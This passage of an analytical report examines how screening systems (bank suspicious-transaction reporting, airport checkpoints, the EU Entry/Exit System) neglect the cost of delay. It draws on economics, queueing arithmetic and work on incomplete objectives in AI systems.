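The American record up to 2004 fits the model. FinCEN, the US Treasury agency that receives the reports, imposed $0.1 million in fines for neglecting to file in 2002 and $35 million in 2004. According to Takáts, annual filings by banks and other deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999, then declined. FinCEN warned in 2005 that institutions were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not the conduct was suspicious. But this evidence comes from one country in a period that includes the attacks of September 2001, and prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, such as prosecutors moving to terrorism cases.

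In a broader test, *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025) compared reports filed in 28 European Union countries from 2006 to 2014 with later convictions. Reports per person rose by almost 240% on average. Countries with more reports also had more convictions, though less than proportionally. When the researchers controlled for fixed differences between countries and for the passage of time, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Convictions averaged only about one a year per 100,000 people, so a modest effect would be easy to miss. The study also didn't measure fines, so it tests whether extra reports are useful, not why banks file them. Its only evidence on banks' motives came from conversations with compliance officers, who spoke of "defensive reports".

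Italy provides evidence on both sides. In 2009 it began asking banks to judge suspicion for themselves instead of applying fixed criteria. Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, concluded that banks then required less evidence before reporting a customer. Dismissed reports rose from 7.5% of those analysed in 2008 to 20.7% in 2009, then fell to 4% by 2011. The researchers attribute the fall to a new computer system at the authority that processes the reports. Their measure of how much evidence banks required is weak because they built it from the number of reports relative to crime, so its decline partly restates the increase in reports.

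*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses a difference-in-differences analysis to compare the change in reporting at inspected Italian banks with the change at others. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. The published version, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks’ reporting of suspicious transactions* (2024), adds suggestive evidence that banks also became better at screening.

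These results fit the crying wolf model, in which pressure improves reporting up to a point and then damages it. Italian banks may have been below that point and American banks above it. An inspector can also criticise a bank's methods, whereas a fine for a missed case only makes it more expensive not to report. So the evidence suggests that one-sided penalties increase reporting, but it doesn't establish that the extra reports are generally worthless.

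### Deterrence

A screener can defend a low threshold by pointing to the people whom screening deters. If 100 in every million passengers would carry a weapon through an unguarded door, but only 10 try when there is a checkpoint, the checkpoint deters 90 people who never appear in any detection count. The 9.5 it catches of the remaining 10 are a small part of its benefit.

More alarms don't always increase deterrence, however. In dalla Pellegrina and colleagues' model, a person launders money if the extra gain exceeds the sanction multiplied by the difference between a guilty person's chance of being reported and an innocent person's. That difference is 90 percentage points if a bank reports 95% of launderers and 5% of other customers, but zero if it reports everyone, because staying honest then offers no protection. At a weapons check, by contrast, the secondary inspection clears harmless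 people and only carriers face punishment, so stopping more people should deter more carriers, at least until nearly all carriers expect to be caught.

Deterrence belongs in the objective as an additional benefit of detection. It can justify a lower threshold, but it doesn't justify giving delay zero weight. A screener can also use deterrence to justify almost any threshold, because nobody can count the people who stayed away.

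### From the specification to the trained model

An organisation can leave delay out of a system's objective without intending to, and the omission often begins when it buys the equipment. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the goals people give to AI systems with commercial contracts, which leave out things that the parties can't observe or a court couldn't verify. A laboratory can verify a scanner's detection rate with prepared bags before delivery. Waiting time depends on crowds and staffing, which the manufacturer doesn't control and so would be reluctant to guarantee against. A minimum detection rate is therefore much easier to write into a specification than a maximum waiting time.

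A minimum detection rate says nothing about how many harmless people the system may stop. The next table shows what happens if the buyer of the checkpoint detector from the first section asks for more detection without a better detector. (It assumes that the scores of carriers and of harmless people follow two normal distributions with the same spread.)

| Required detection rate | Carriers caught per million people | Harmless people stopped per million |
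|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.5 | 50,000 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 168,000 |
| 99.9% | 9.99 | 421,000 |

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 99.9% causes about 2.8 million extra false alarms for each additional carrier caught. At $2 of staff time each, these false alarms cost $5.6 million, which seems worthwhile to prevent a $10 million loss. If each stopped person also loses $10 worth of time, the total cost is about $34 million.

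Specifications can also cap the false-alarm rate, which helps but doesn't limit the wait. If the crowd grows from 300 people an hour to 380, a 5% false-alarm rate produces 19 flags an hour instead of 15, which makes the average visit in the running example five times as long.

Engineers also leave out the delay when they train the model. A common practice is to set a target for *recall*, the machine-learning term for the detection rate, and choose whatever threshold reaches it on test data. Another is to give rare cases extra weight during training so that the model doesn't ignore them. A standard option weights each class in inverse proportion to its frequency. With 10 carriers per million people, a missed carrier then counts as much as 99,999 false alarms. Using that ratio as *R* in the formula 1 / (1 + *R*) gives a threshold of 1 in 100,000, which is the base rate, so the system stops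 anyone who is more suspicious than average. The ratio comes entirely from how rare threats are, not from a comparison of the harm of a miss with the harm of a delay.

Training data make the omission hard to notice. A typical record holds an image or a payment and a label for whether it was a threat, with no field for the time anyone lost. Adding a timestamp wouldn't be enough, because the delay that an inspection causes to others depends on how busy the line was and who arrived later. Engineers would need to connect the detector's data to a model of the queue, and different departments or companies may run the two. (What European law requires border agencies to record is a subject for the section on the Entry/Exit System.)

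The data also lack outcomes for most people whom the system didn't stop. At the checkpoint, inspectors find out whether roughly 50,000 people per million are carriers and let the other 950,000 through, including an average of 0.5 carriers. If engineers label all of those people harmless, a retrained model will underestimate the danger from anyone who resembles a missed carrier, and the system will stop too few people.

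But the missing outcomes also make it difficult to defend a higher threshold, because nobody can show that it would let through few additional threats. Random checks would provide that evidence only slowly. If inspectors checked a random 1% of the people the system let through, they would find one missed carrier for about every 200 million passengers. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues had the same problem in Italy, where they had figures for dismissed reports but had to infer missed laundering from their theory.

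When missed threats are hard to count, evaluators may measure activity instead. Jensen and colleagues note that international evaluations of anti-money-laundering systems treat the number of suspicious transaction reports as a measure of success. By that measure, a country does better when its banks file more false alarms.

### What happens to a value that the objective leaves out

In economics, a principal–agent problem is a mismatch between the person who delegates a task and whoever carries it out. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats an AI system with an incompletely defined objective as a standard case. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when leaving something out of the objective does serious damage.

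The model has a human who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective covers only some of them. The human always prefers more of each attribute, but raising any attribute uses some of a limited supply of resources. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot keeps raising its score on its objective until it reaches the best achievable score, or without end if there is no best score.

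Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. The proof is that if a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and get a better score. So the process couldn't have settled.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. The human values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. Their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose each starts at 5, for a total of 20, and the robot's objective includes only revenue and engagement. If the other two can't go below zero, the robot reduces them to zero and raises revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each. Its score rises from 10 to 14.1, while total value falls from 20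 to 14.1.

The second theorem gives conditions under which the human can end up worse off by any amount. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or very bad, and at least one attribute left out of the objective must be able to fall very far. The first condition holds, for example, if each attribute adds less value per unit of resources as it increases, and if total value and total resource use are both sums over the attributes.

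Screening fits part of this description. Security and travellers' time are both valuable, staff time is limited, and a screener can often increase security by letting people wait longer. A screener that gives no weight to false alarms fills the inspection lane to capacity, as the first theorem predicts.

A screener that counts its staff costs stops inspecting people once the threshold reaches *k*/*B*, but it can still increase the delay by employing fewer inspectors. At 15 flags an hour, reducing the lane's capacity from 20 people an hour to 16 saves a fifth of the staff and lengthens the average visit from 12 minutes to an hour. If the objective leaves out waiting time, the screener should keep cutting staff until capacity barely exceeds the flag rate. The theorem's logic then applies to the staffing budget instead of the threshold.

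Other assumptions fit less well. The harm from waiting is large but bounded, because people eventually leave or miss their flights, so the second theorem doesn't strictly apply. Most organisations also don't optimise relentlessly. A manager may leave a threshold where the manufacturer set it and revise the roster once a year, although software that continually adjusted both would come closer to the model's assumptions. The model is therefore a better guide to the direction of the error than to its size. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss can be avoided if the robot must hold the missing attributes constant, which at a checkpoint would mean a limit on waiting.

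### When screening uses up the whole benefit

In a related model of hiring, the effort applicants spend on passing the screening can cancel out almost everything they gain by passing. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, study an employer who fills a fixed number of jobs. The employer can see applicants' credentials and work history but has to infer their other qualities from material they produce, such as cover letters and take-home assignments. Applicants can spend effort to make themselves look better in this material than they are, and AI tools reduce that effort by different amounts for different people. The employer wants the best hires and ignores how much effort applicants spend.

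As applicants differ more in how easily they can polish their material, the employer can learn less from it about who is good. Any rule that is nearly best for the employer then selects almost the same people as credentials alone would. The loss to society from letting the employer choose the rule becomes almost exactly the applicants' total effort. No applicant puts in more effort than the job is worth to them, because they can always submit honest material with no effort.

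Qian and Yu prove that the effort can get arbitrarily close to the ceiling. In their example, credentials already determine whom the employer should hire, but the employer also demands a very polished report from those people. AI makes everyone better at producing reports, and this shared improvement grows much faster than the differences between applicants. The employer raises the requirement along with it, so that even the least able applicant must put in effort worth slightly less than the job. Because the differences between applicants are now small relative to their abilities, nearly everyone hired puts in almost that much effort. If 100 people each get a job worth $10,000 more to them than their alternative, their combined effort in applying could be equivalent to almost the whole $1 million.

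The employer could hire the same 100 people without asking for any reports, but it is indifferent between the two rules because its objective doesn't include the applicants' effort. The theorem therefore implies only that an employer with this objective has no reason to avoid the wasteful rule, not that employers will choose it.

At a checkpoint, waiting doesn't improve a traveller's chance of getting through, and travellers often learn how long the line is only after buying a ticket. Someone who has already paid for a trip may wait longer than they would have accepted in advance, so the ceiling on how long people will wait is less reliable at checkpoints. But the screener can still be indifferent to the delay. If a check no longer changes who gets through, and the screener has already paid for the staff, it can keep the check at no cost to itself while travellers continue to wait.

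### When someone does answer for delay

Screeners face some pressure to consider waiting. Travellers complain, airlines lobby, and TSA had to respond to public estimates of delay when it authorised body scanners. If complaints make the screener bear a share *a* of the cost of delay, its threshold becomes (*k* + *aD*)/*B*. In the running example, a share of 25% raises the numerator from $2 to $12, and the threshold from 1 in 5 million to about 1 in 830,000.

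This pressure is probably uneven. Journalists cover a line that reaches the street but may ignore an extra 10 minutes for each of a million people. A screener held accountable only for spectacular delays will open another lane on the worst days and leave its threshold unchanged on the others. Organised groups can also draw attention to the harm from delays more easily than scattered individuals can.

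Recent US anti-money-laundering proposals show what happens when an organised group bears the cost. FinCEN (2026) proposed in April that once a bank has properly set up its anti-money-laundering programme, regulators could take certain actions against the bank only for the most serious failures in running the programme. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026) explains that a programme could count as effective without preventing every minor misuse. In the incentive model, the proposal would reduce *B*. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July.

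FinCEN has also told banks that they don't have to document a decision not to report a customer, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. Banks had been writing up these decisions to protect themselves, which made letting a customer through more expensive than necessary.

Both changes should reduce defensive reporting. But FinCEN set out to reduce the burden on banks, and its summary of the proposed rule lists no benefit for customers whom banks wrongly report. Those customers may gain anyway if banks file fewer reports, but the bank's calculation still doesn't include their losses as a separate term.

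## What airport security delays cost, and what they buy

Airport checkpoints are one of the few places where researchers have studied both how much waiting harms travellers and how much safety the checks provide. The evidence on the harm from waiting is much better than the evidence on safety.

### What an hour in line is worth

Economists value an hour of someone's time by how much that person would pay to save it. One method is to ask people to choose between trips that differ in price and duration, then calculate how many dollars a minute is worth to them. Holguín-Veras, Xu and Bhat (2012), in *An assessment of the impacts of inspection times*, did this with 214 New Yorkers, who chose between planes, trains and cars for imaginary business trips in the northeastern United States. In their model, each minute of travel lowers a trip's appeal by 0.0367 points, and each dollar of the traveller's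 own money lowers it by about 0.018 points at the group's typical income. A minute is therefore worth about $2, and an hour $122. When an employer pays, people are more willing to spend the money, and the value rises to $343 an hour.

The researchers called these values relatively high and suspected that the form of their model had inflated them. Other figures are far lower. *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) used a survey in which business travellers would pay $37 to save an hour and other travellers $17, an average of about $25. TSA used $43.44 in its analysis of body scanners.

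The value of time also depends on where people wait. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, surveyed about 1,200 air passengers and found that they would pay more to cut time in a security line than time at the gate. The accompanying guidebook, *Passenger Value of Time, Benefit-Cost Analysis and Airport Capital Investment Decisions* (2015), divides a trip into ten parts so that planners can value each separately.

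This finding matters because a shorter line often moves the waiting to the gate. If a traveller arrives at the same time as before and the flight leaves on schedule, 10 minutes saved in line become 10 more minutes at the gate. The traveller gains only to the extent that waiting at the gate is better than waiting in line. To gain the full value of those 10 minutes, they must leave home later, which they will do only if they trust the line to be short.

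For a national total, the missing number is the average wait. In March 2026, VMD, a company that runs checkpoints at the Kansas City and Orlando Sanford airports, posted that travellers were getting through in less than three minutes, according to Black Enterprise's *At Least 20 Airports In The U.S. Don’t Have TSA* (2026). That is a contractor describing its own work, so it makes a reasonable low figure. For a high one, TSA announced a goal in 2001 that 95% of passengers would wait no more than 10 minutes. The table multiplies each wait by the 904 million people TSA screened in 2024. (The hourly values come from different years, and the table doesn't adjust them for inflation.)

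| Value of an hour | Source of the value | If everyone waits 3 minutes | If everyone waits 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | Survey average in Blalock and colleagues | $1.1 billion a year | $3.8 billion a year |
| $43.44 | TSA's body-scanner analysis | $2.0 billion | $6.5 billion |
| $122 | Holguín-Veras and colleagues, traveller pays | $5.5 billion | $18.4 billion |
| $343 | Holguín-Veras and colleagues, employer pays | $15.5 billion | $51.7 billion |

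The choice of hourly value changes the total almost fourteenfold, much more than the choice between a 3-minute and a 10-minute wait. The two highest values come from a small group imagining business trips, so they don't represent the whole country well. With the two lower values, the annual cost is between $1 billion and $7 billion.

Even that may leave out most of the lost time. Travellers arrived an average of 82 minutes before departure in early 2001, and after the September attacks airlines told them to allow up to two hours. If everyone allowed the full two hours, they would arrive an average of 38 minutes earlier. That is far longer than the wait in line, though they would spend most of it at the gate, where waiting is less of a burden.

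### Travellers who stopped flying

Some people respond to delay by not flying. Before the 2001 attacks, about 5% of checked bags in the United States went through screening. Congress then required airports to screen all of them by the end of 2002. At most airports, passengers had to take their bags from the ticket counter to a separate screening area. The largest machines handled 150 to 200 bags an hour and gave false alarms on almost 30% of them, which then needed a manual check.

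Blalock and colleagues measured the effect of bag screening on demand by comparing the change in passenger numbers at airports that had started screening with the change at airports that hadn't. New York's JFK airport, for example, began screening bags in the last quarter of 2002, when Atlanta hadn't yet started. The researchers used a 10% sample of domestic tickets from 1999 to 2003.

Baggage screening reduced the number of people starting trips by about 6% overall and about 9% at the 50 busiest airports. On trips under 500 miles from those airports, where driving is a realistic alternative, the fall was about 16%. The overall estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 11%.

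A drop in demand at an airport could have other causes, such as construction or a weak local economy, so the researchers also looked at connecting passengers, who board the same flights at the same airport but don't go through security there. The number of connecting passengers did not fall. Fares and the number of flights didn't change noticeably when baggage screening began, so they don't explain the drop either.

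The size of the effect is also plausible. The typical one-way journey cost about $330, including the ticket and the traveller's time. If baggage screening added 30 minutes, valued at $25 an hour, it raised that cost by $12.50, or 3.8%. Earlier studies had found that a 1% rise in the cost of flying reduces demand by at least 1.6%, which implies a fall of about 6%. But the researchers assumed the 30 minutes because they couldn't find any measurements of the added time. With 15 minutes, the predicted fall is half as large.

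TSA's takeover of passenger screening from private companies had no clear effect on demand for air travel, even though the new checks were more rigorous. One possible reason is that TSA hired many more people. Private companies had employed about 16,200 screeners, and by the end of 2002 TSA had 56,000 for passengers and bags combined. Greater public confidence could also have offset the inconvenience.

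The study is best known for its estimate of road deaths. Driving is more dangerous than flying, so screening that pushes travellers onto the roads can kill people. The calculation has three steps:

- Baggage screening prevented 3.2 million trips in the last quarter of 2002.
- Each trip would have involved an average of 2.7 flights, for a total of about 8.6 million boardings.
- In separate research on the months after the attacks, the same authors had found 15 extra road deaths for every million fewer boardings. That gives about 129 deaths.

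This estimate is probably too high. US roads had about 1.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles at the time. If all 3.2 million travellers had driven alone for the study's typical round trip of about 2,430 miles, that rate would give about 117 deaths. But some stayed home or took a train, some shared cars, and flying fell most on short trips. The calculation also applies the 6% fall to all passengers in that quarter, although the study assumes that 33 of the 50 busiest airports didn't start screening bags until January 1, 2003.

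A more dramatic claim is that airport security causes 500 or more extra road deaths a year. Schneier (2013), in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, traced it to this research. The number is probably 129 multiplied by four, which assumes the effect lasted. Blalock and colleagues could not test that assumption because every airport was screening bags by early 2003, leaving none for comparison. They expected demand to recover as airports installed better equipment. Seven airports had already put the machines behind the ticket counter, where screening took none of the passenger's time.

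People often cite a still larger estimate alongside these. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) estimated 327 extra driving deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in all. Those deaths came from the public's whole response to the attacks, including fear of flying, so the estimate doesn't measure deaths caused by screening.

### The last ten minutes

If delay is this costly, it might seem that airports should make lines as short as possible. Holguín-Veras and colleagues found that the last few minutes are hardly worth removing. They simulated a large airport with arrival patterns from Atlanta and inspection times from Tampa, and varied the number of screening lanes. Their survey model then predicted how many people would fly at each inspection time, which includes the wait, and how much better off travellers would be. These are selected results, in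 millions of dollars over ten years:

| Lanes | Average inspection time | Benefit to travellers | Cost of screening | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 111 minutes | $27 | $52 | −$25 |
| 20 | 39 minutes | $203 | $105 | $98 |
| 28 | 20 minutes | $266 | $147 | $119 |
| 32 | 14 minutes | $291 | $168 | $123 |
| 36 | 10 minutes | $309 | $189 | $120 |
| 42 | 4 minutes | $333 | $220 | $113 |

Going from 10 lanes to 28 brings travellers an extra $239 million in benefits and costs $94 million. Going from 28 to 36, which cuts the time from 20 minutes to 10, brings $43 million and costs $42 million. The researchers concluded that TSA should consider relaxing its 10-minute goal to 15 or 20. (They put the saving from a 15-minute goal at $18 million a year for each airport, but their own table gives $21 million over the whole ten years.)

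This is consistent with the finding that baggage screening drove travellers away, since both studies imply that an extra half hour of waiting is expensive. The simulation also shows that each additional lane helps less as the line gets shorter, as queueing theory predicts.

But the best inspection time depends heavily on the value of time. Halving the benefits in the full table moves the best choice to 20 lanes and 39 minutes, while doubling them moves it to 46 lanes and about 2 minutes. The researchers' hourly values were already several times TSA's, so with a more ordinary value the best wait would be longer than 15 minutes. They described their results as order-of-magnitude estimates and warned that the best time depends on local conditions.

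The simulation also assumes that the checks are equally thorough however many lanes are open. It always sends 10% of passengers to secondary screening and, oddly, turns away another 10%. So it can help an airport decide how many lanes to build but not how many people to stop.

Xu, Holguin-Veras and Bhat's *An Assessment of the Impacts of Inspection Time*, an undated earlier version of the paper, says that security agencies have no natural incentive to minimize inspection times, except to avoid complaints from passengers and politicians. This agrees with the incentive model in the previous section.

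### How much safety the checkpoint adds

The most detailed attempts to value the security itself come from Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist. Their method, set out in Stewart and Mueller (2014), in *Cost-benefit analysis of airport security*, compares the cost of a measure with the losses it should prevent. In simplified form, a measure is worth having if

$$N \times L \times \Delta R > C$$

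where *N* is the number of attempted attacks a year, *L* is the loss from a successful one, Δ*R* is how much the measure reduces an attempt's chance of success, and *C* is the measure's annual cost. Nobody knows *N*, so they often turn the question around and ask how many attempts there would have to be for the measure to break even. The answer is *C* / (*L* × Δ*R*).

Stewart and Mueller (2018) estimate Δ*R* in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*. They list 18 obstacles that might stop a terrorist group from destroying an airliner with a bomb carried by a passenger. These include police work, the checkpoint, other passengers, a faulty bomb, and an aircraft that survives the explosion. Each has a probability of stopping the attack, which succeeds only if none of them stops it. With every obstacle in place, an attempt has a 6.9% chance of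 success. Without the checkpoint, which they assume stops 30% of the bombers who reach it, the chance is 9.9%. The checkpoint therefore reduces the chance of success by 3 percentage points.

Checkpoints cost an estimated $3.5 billion a year. In earlier work on body scanners, Stewart and Mueller assumed that a successful attack would cause losses of $2 billion to $50 billion. On these figures, checkpoints would break even at about 2.4 attempted bombings a year if the loss were $50 billion, and about 59 if it were $2 billion. As of 2018, nobody had tried to bomb an airliner in the United States for several decades.

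The calculation has two large gaps that weaken its case against the checkpoint. It counts only bombs, while checkpoints also stop guns and make hijacking harder. It also leaves out deterrence, which may be a large part of the benefit. When Stewart and Mueller add deterrence to all the layers, the overall reduction in risk rises from 93% to more than 98%.

The 30% is also a judgement. Because there was little data on how often each layer works, they described its chances in words and converted the words into numbers. "Probably not", for instance, became 25%. They call the results robust because the overall reduction in risk barely changes when one of these numbers does. If the checkpoint stopped 45% of bombers instead of 30%, the overall reduction would rise only from 93.1% to 94.6%. But the verdict on any single layer is not robust, because the same change would make the checkpoint's own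 contribution half as large again and cut the number of attempts needed to justify it by a third.

The $3.5 billion does not include travellers' time. Adding $2 billion for that time, based on a 3-minute wait and TSA's value of time, raises the break-even point from about 2.4 attempts a year to 3.7. The 2014 study of airport terminals explicitly excluded the cost of inconveniencing and deterring passengers.

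That study also noted that a security line is a target, because anyone can bring a bomb into the area before the checkpoint. It cited a RAND estimate that Los Angeles airport could shorten its lines by 80–90% by spending about $5 million a year on extra staff and screening lanes. Stewart and Mueller doubted that the threat of attack justified this kind of extra protection. But if travellers' time is worth $25 an hour, the $5 million would pay for itself if it saved them 200,000 hours, or 36 seconds each at an airport with 20 million departing passengers a year.

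### What covert tests found

The most direct evidence on detection comes from investigators who try to carry forbidden items through checkpoints. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover teams from the Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or weapons past officers in 67 of 70 tests. In 2017, it reported a failure rate of around 80% in a later round of tests.

These results suggest that checkpoints detected about 4% of the test items in the first round and perhaps 20% in the second. If 4% were also the chance of stopping a real bomber, the break-even point in the calculation above would rise from 2.4 attempts a year to about 16; at 20%, it would rise to about 3.5. Checkpoints probably perform better against real attackers, who are often incompetent and can't practise as freely as a government team that knows the procedures.

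The rates don't show whether longer checks detect more. The two rounds may have used different items and methods, and TSA changed its training and procedures in between. A proper comparison would send the same items through fast and slow versions of the same check. A low detection rate does weaken one defence of delay, though, because a long wait doesn't prove that the inspection works.

### Lighter checks for vetted travellers

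TSA PreCheck puts the earlier idea of fast and thorough lanes into practice, with quicker screening for travellers who submit to a background check.

Stewart and Mueller estimate that PreCheck raises the checkpoint's chance of stopping a bomber from 25% to 30% when half of all passengers use it. PreCheck lowers the chance by nearly 40% for passengers whom TSA considers low-risk, which would make it about 15% in the PreCheck lane. Because officers can give high-risk passengers more attention, the chance for them rises by close to 30%, which would make it about 32.5%.

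Whether this improves security depends on how many attackers get into the faster lane. If *q* is that share and the rest receive the closer check, the average chance of stopping an attacker is 0.15*q* + 0.325(1 − *q*), which is above the original 25% if *q* is less than about 43%. The estimate of 30% corresponds to a *q* of about 14%. The background check therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but a group that recruits people with clean records could undo the improvement.

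An earlier study by the same pair, which Skift (2016) described, assumed that 1 passenger in 100 million is a terrorist. It found that PreCheck would lower the risk of an attack by 1% at best and raise it by 0.1% at worst, while saving TSA $110 million a year. On these figures, PreCheck mainly saves money and time, and its effect on security is close to zero.

The same study found no harm in "managed inclusion", in which TSA sent some unvetted passengers to PreCheck lanes when there was room. But GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that TSA had not tested how well that process worked as a whole. Some of the support for PreCheck comes from its designers. *What airline passengers want most* (Chaffee, 2017) describes a study, co-written by one of the principal architects of TSA's screening system, that recommended expanding expedited screening. The argument may still be right, but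 independent tests of the lanes would be more convincing than further models.

### The lines of March 2026

In early 2026, a partial government shutdown left TSA officers without pay for 44 days. Hundreds quit and others stopped coming to work. By late March, waits had reached three to five hours at certain times in Houston, Atlanta and New York, according to Michigan Public's *As TSA agents miss another paycheck* (2026). At the value TSA assigns to travellers' time, a four-hour wait costs each traveller about $174, not counting any missed flight.

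A shortage of officers caused the delays, not a new threat or a lower threshold for stopping people. When a checkpoint is already close to capacity, even a small shortage can make the line very long.

Delays also spread to airports with enough staff. Seewer (2026), in *Airports complain early bird travelers are making TSA lines even worse*, reported that pictures of long lines led travellers to arrive far too early, even at airports where waits were manageable. Some of those airports asked people to come later. Each traveller had a good reason to leave extra time, but together they created a peak the airport hadn't staffed for. An estimate that counts only minutes in line would miss most of the time these travellers lost.

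Twenty US airports, the largest of which is San Francisco, use private companies to screen passengers under TSA's rules. Several of them had short lines throughout, which supporters of privatization took as evidence for their case. But the private companies kept paying their staff, so the comparison mostly shows what happens when workers don't get paid. The Points Guy, a travel site, also noted that most of these airports are medium-sized or smaller, and small airports may have had shorter lines anyway.

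Some airports with federal officers also avoided long lines. *What to know about TSA Gold+* (Ramirez Uribe, 2026) reports that the head of Dallas Fort Worth airport told Congress in May that the airport had no long lines during the shutdown. Officials in Salt Lake City credited newer technology and their efforts to support unpaid officers, according to KSL's *Salt Lake airport bucked national trend during TSA funding lapse*. A fair test would compare similar airports when both groups of screeners were being paid.

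The government has since introduced Gold+, a programme that will let airports hire private screening companies to choose and maintain the equipment as well as supply the staff. Tampa, Charleston and Des Moines were the first to join, and Tampa aims to start in May 2027. As of July 2026, TSA had not explained in detail how it would ensure that the companies meet its security standards. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a large expansion of private screening would raise questions about how TSA oversees everything from technology to screeners' efficiency. If the contracts don't cover waiting times, a company that keeps what it saves on staff may have even more reason than TSA to neglect delay.

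### Slower scanners for low-risk bags

TSA is also replacing the X-ray machines that check carry-on bags with computed tomography (CT) scanners, which produce 3D images. Sheldon Jacobson, who co-wrote the study of fast and thorough lanes described earlier and helped design PreCheck, objects to using them for everyone. In *Bigger isn't always better when it comes to airport security* (2026), he accepts that CT scanners can find threats that older machines may miss, such as liquid explosives. But CT scanners are slower, hold up the line longer when they flag a bag, and cost as much as $800,000 each, compared with up to $65,000 for an older machine.

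Jacobson proposes using CT scanners in standard lanes, keeping the older machines in PreCheck lanes, and spending the savings on enrolling more people in PreCheck, possibly for free. He calls the present plan "over-screening" because it gives the closest inspection to the bags of people TSA has already judged low-risk.

His article includes no reply from TSA and no figures for how much slower the new scanners are. The scanners also save some time, because passengers no longer need to take items out of their bags. The net delay could therefore be small, but even a small delay would matter. Suppose a scanner checks 150 passengers an hour for 12 hours a day. If it adds 10 seconds per passenger, it takes up about 1,800 hours of their time a year, worth about $79,000 at TSA's rate. Over ten years, that is slightly more than the $735,000 price difference between the two machines, not counting the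 extra wait that each slow scan causes for the people behind.

The case for using the older machines in PreCheck lanes also depends on the background check. A group that got a member into PreCheck would face both a lighter check of that person and a weaker check of their bag. Jacobson leaves open whether vetted passengers can use the older machines without a loss of security, and covert tests of both machines in PreCheck lanes could help answer that question.

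## The European Union's Entry/Exit System, 2025–2026

The Entry/Exit System (EES) is a European Union database that records when non-EU nationals on short visits enter and leave 29 European countries. It began operating on October 12, 2025, and replaces passport stamps. Since then, airports have reported waits of several hours at passport control. Airlines and the European Commission, the EU's executive, disagree about how common these waits are and what causes them. The system's official statistics can't settle the argument because they include how many people border guards turn away but not how long travelers wait in line.

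The EES registers faces and fingerprints, compares them with earlier records, and applies fixed rules, such as the limit of 90 days' stay in any 180. It doesn't estimate how dangerous a traveller is, and its face-matching software uses a threshold only to decide whether two images show the same person. The EES therefore has no learned threat score, but the delay it causes still goes uncounted. Every traveller covered by the rules has to register, and the delay comes mainly from how long each check takes, not from how many people the system flags.

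### What each traveller has to do

The Schengen Borders Code, which the EU's legal database EUR-Lex publishes in consolidated form, sets out the steps for a first visit at a border post with self-service kiosks:

- The kiosk reads the chip in the passport, confirms that it is genuine, and compares the photo on it with the traveller's face.
- It searches for an existing file. If there is none, the traveller enters their data at the kiosk.
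- A border guard checks that the passport is the one used at the kiosk and that the face matches. For travellers who don't need a visa, the guard also checks their fingerprints. The guard then collects anything the kiosk couldn't and decides whether to let the person in.

A guard is therefore still needed on a first visit, even with a kiosk. On later trips, a registered traveller can complete the check at a kiosk and leave through an automatic gate, unless something fails or raises doubt. The average check should get shorter as more travellers have files, so some of the first-year delay comes from starting the system and is temporary.

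### How 70 seconds becomes several hours

On April 10, 2026, the first day of full operation, the Commission announced that registering a traveller takes 70 seconds on average. It called this "a very short time period" given the value of entering the EU, in a statement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission welcomes the fully operational Entry/Exit System*. By July, airports and airlines were reporting waits of two to five hours at busy times, according to *NO suspension of new EES immigration rules despite queue complaints* (Corry, 2026). Both figures can be right, because the 70 seconds doesn't include time spent in line.

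Longer checks can delay people by far more than the extra time each check takes. In December 2025, ACI EUROPE, which represents airports, reported in *Review of Schengen Entry-Exit System urgently needed to avoid systemic disruptions* (2025) that border checks at airports were taking up to 70% longer. Suppose 33 people an hour arrive at a desk where checks average one minute. The desk is busy 55% of the time, and the simple queueing formula used earlier gives an average of 2.2 minutes per person, including the check. If each check takes 70% longer, the desk is busy 93.5% of the time and the average rises to about 26 minutes. The extra 42 seconds per check therefore adds about 24 minutes to the average visit. At this slower pace, the desk could not keep up with 36 arrivals an hour.

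The longest waits probably come from peaks in arrivals, which that formula leaves out. *European border queues lengthen as ees flexibility rules expire* (Corry, 2026) put the time per passenger at 20 seconds before the change and 90 seconds after it. Suppose three flights land together with 540 non-EU passengers and five desks are open. The desks would clear the line in 36 minutes at 20 seconds per passenger, 2 hours and 6 minutes at the Commission's 70 seconds, and 2 hours and 42 minutes at 90 seconds. A second group of flights could push the wait toward five hours, even if every machine worked properly.

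Travel Weekly reported that a Commission spokesperson blamed the delays on factors that existed before the EES, such as flights concentrated in certain slots. Spreading out the flights in the example would remove most of the waiting. But the same three flights caused a line of only 36 minutes when checks were short. The effects of bunched flights and longer checks multiply, so neither is the sole cause.

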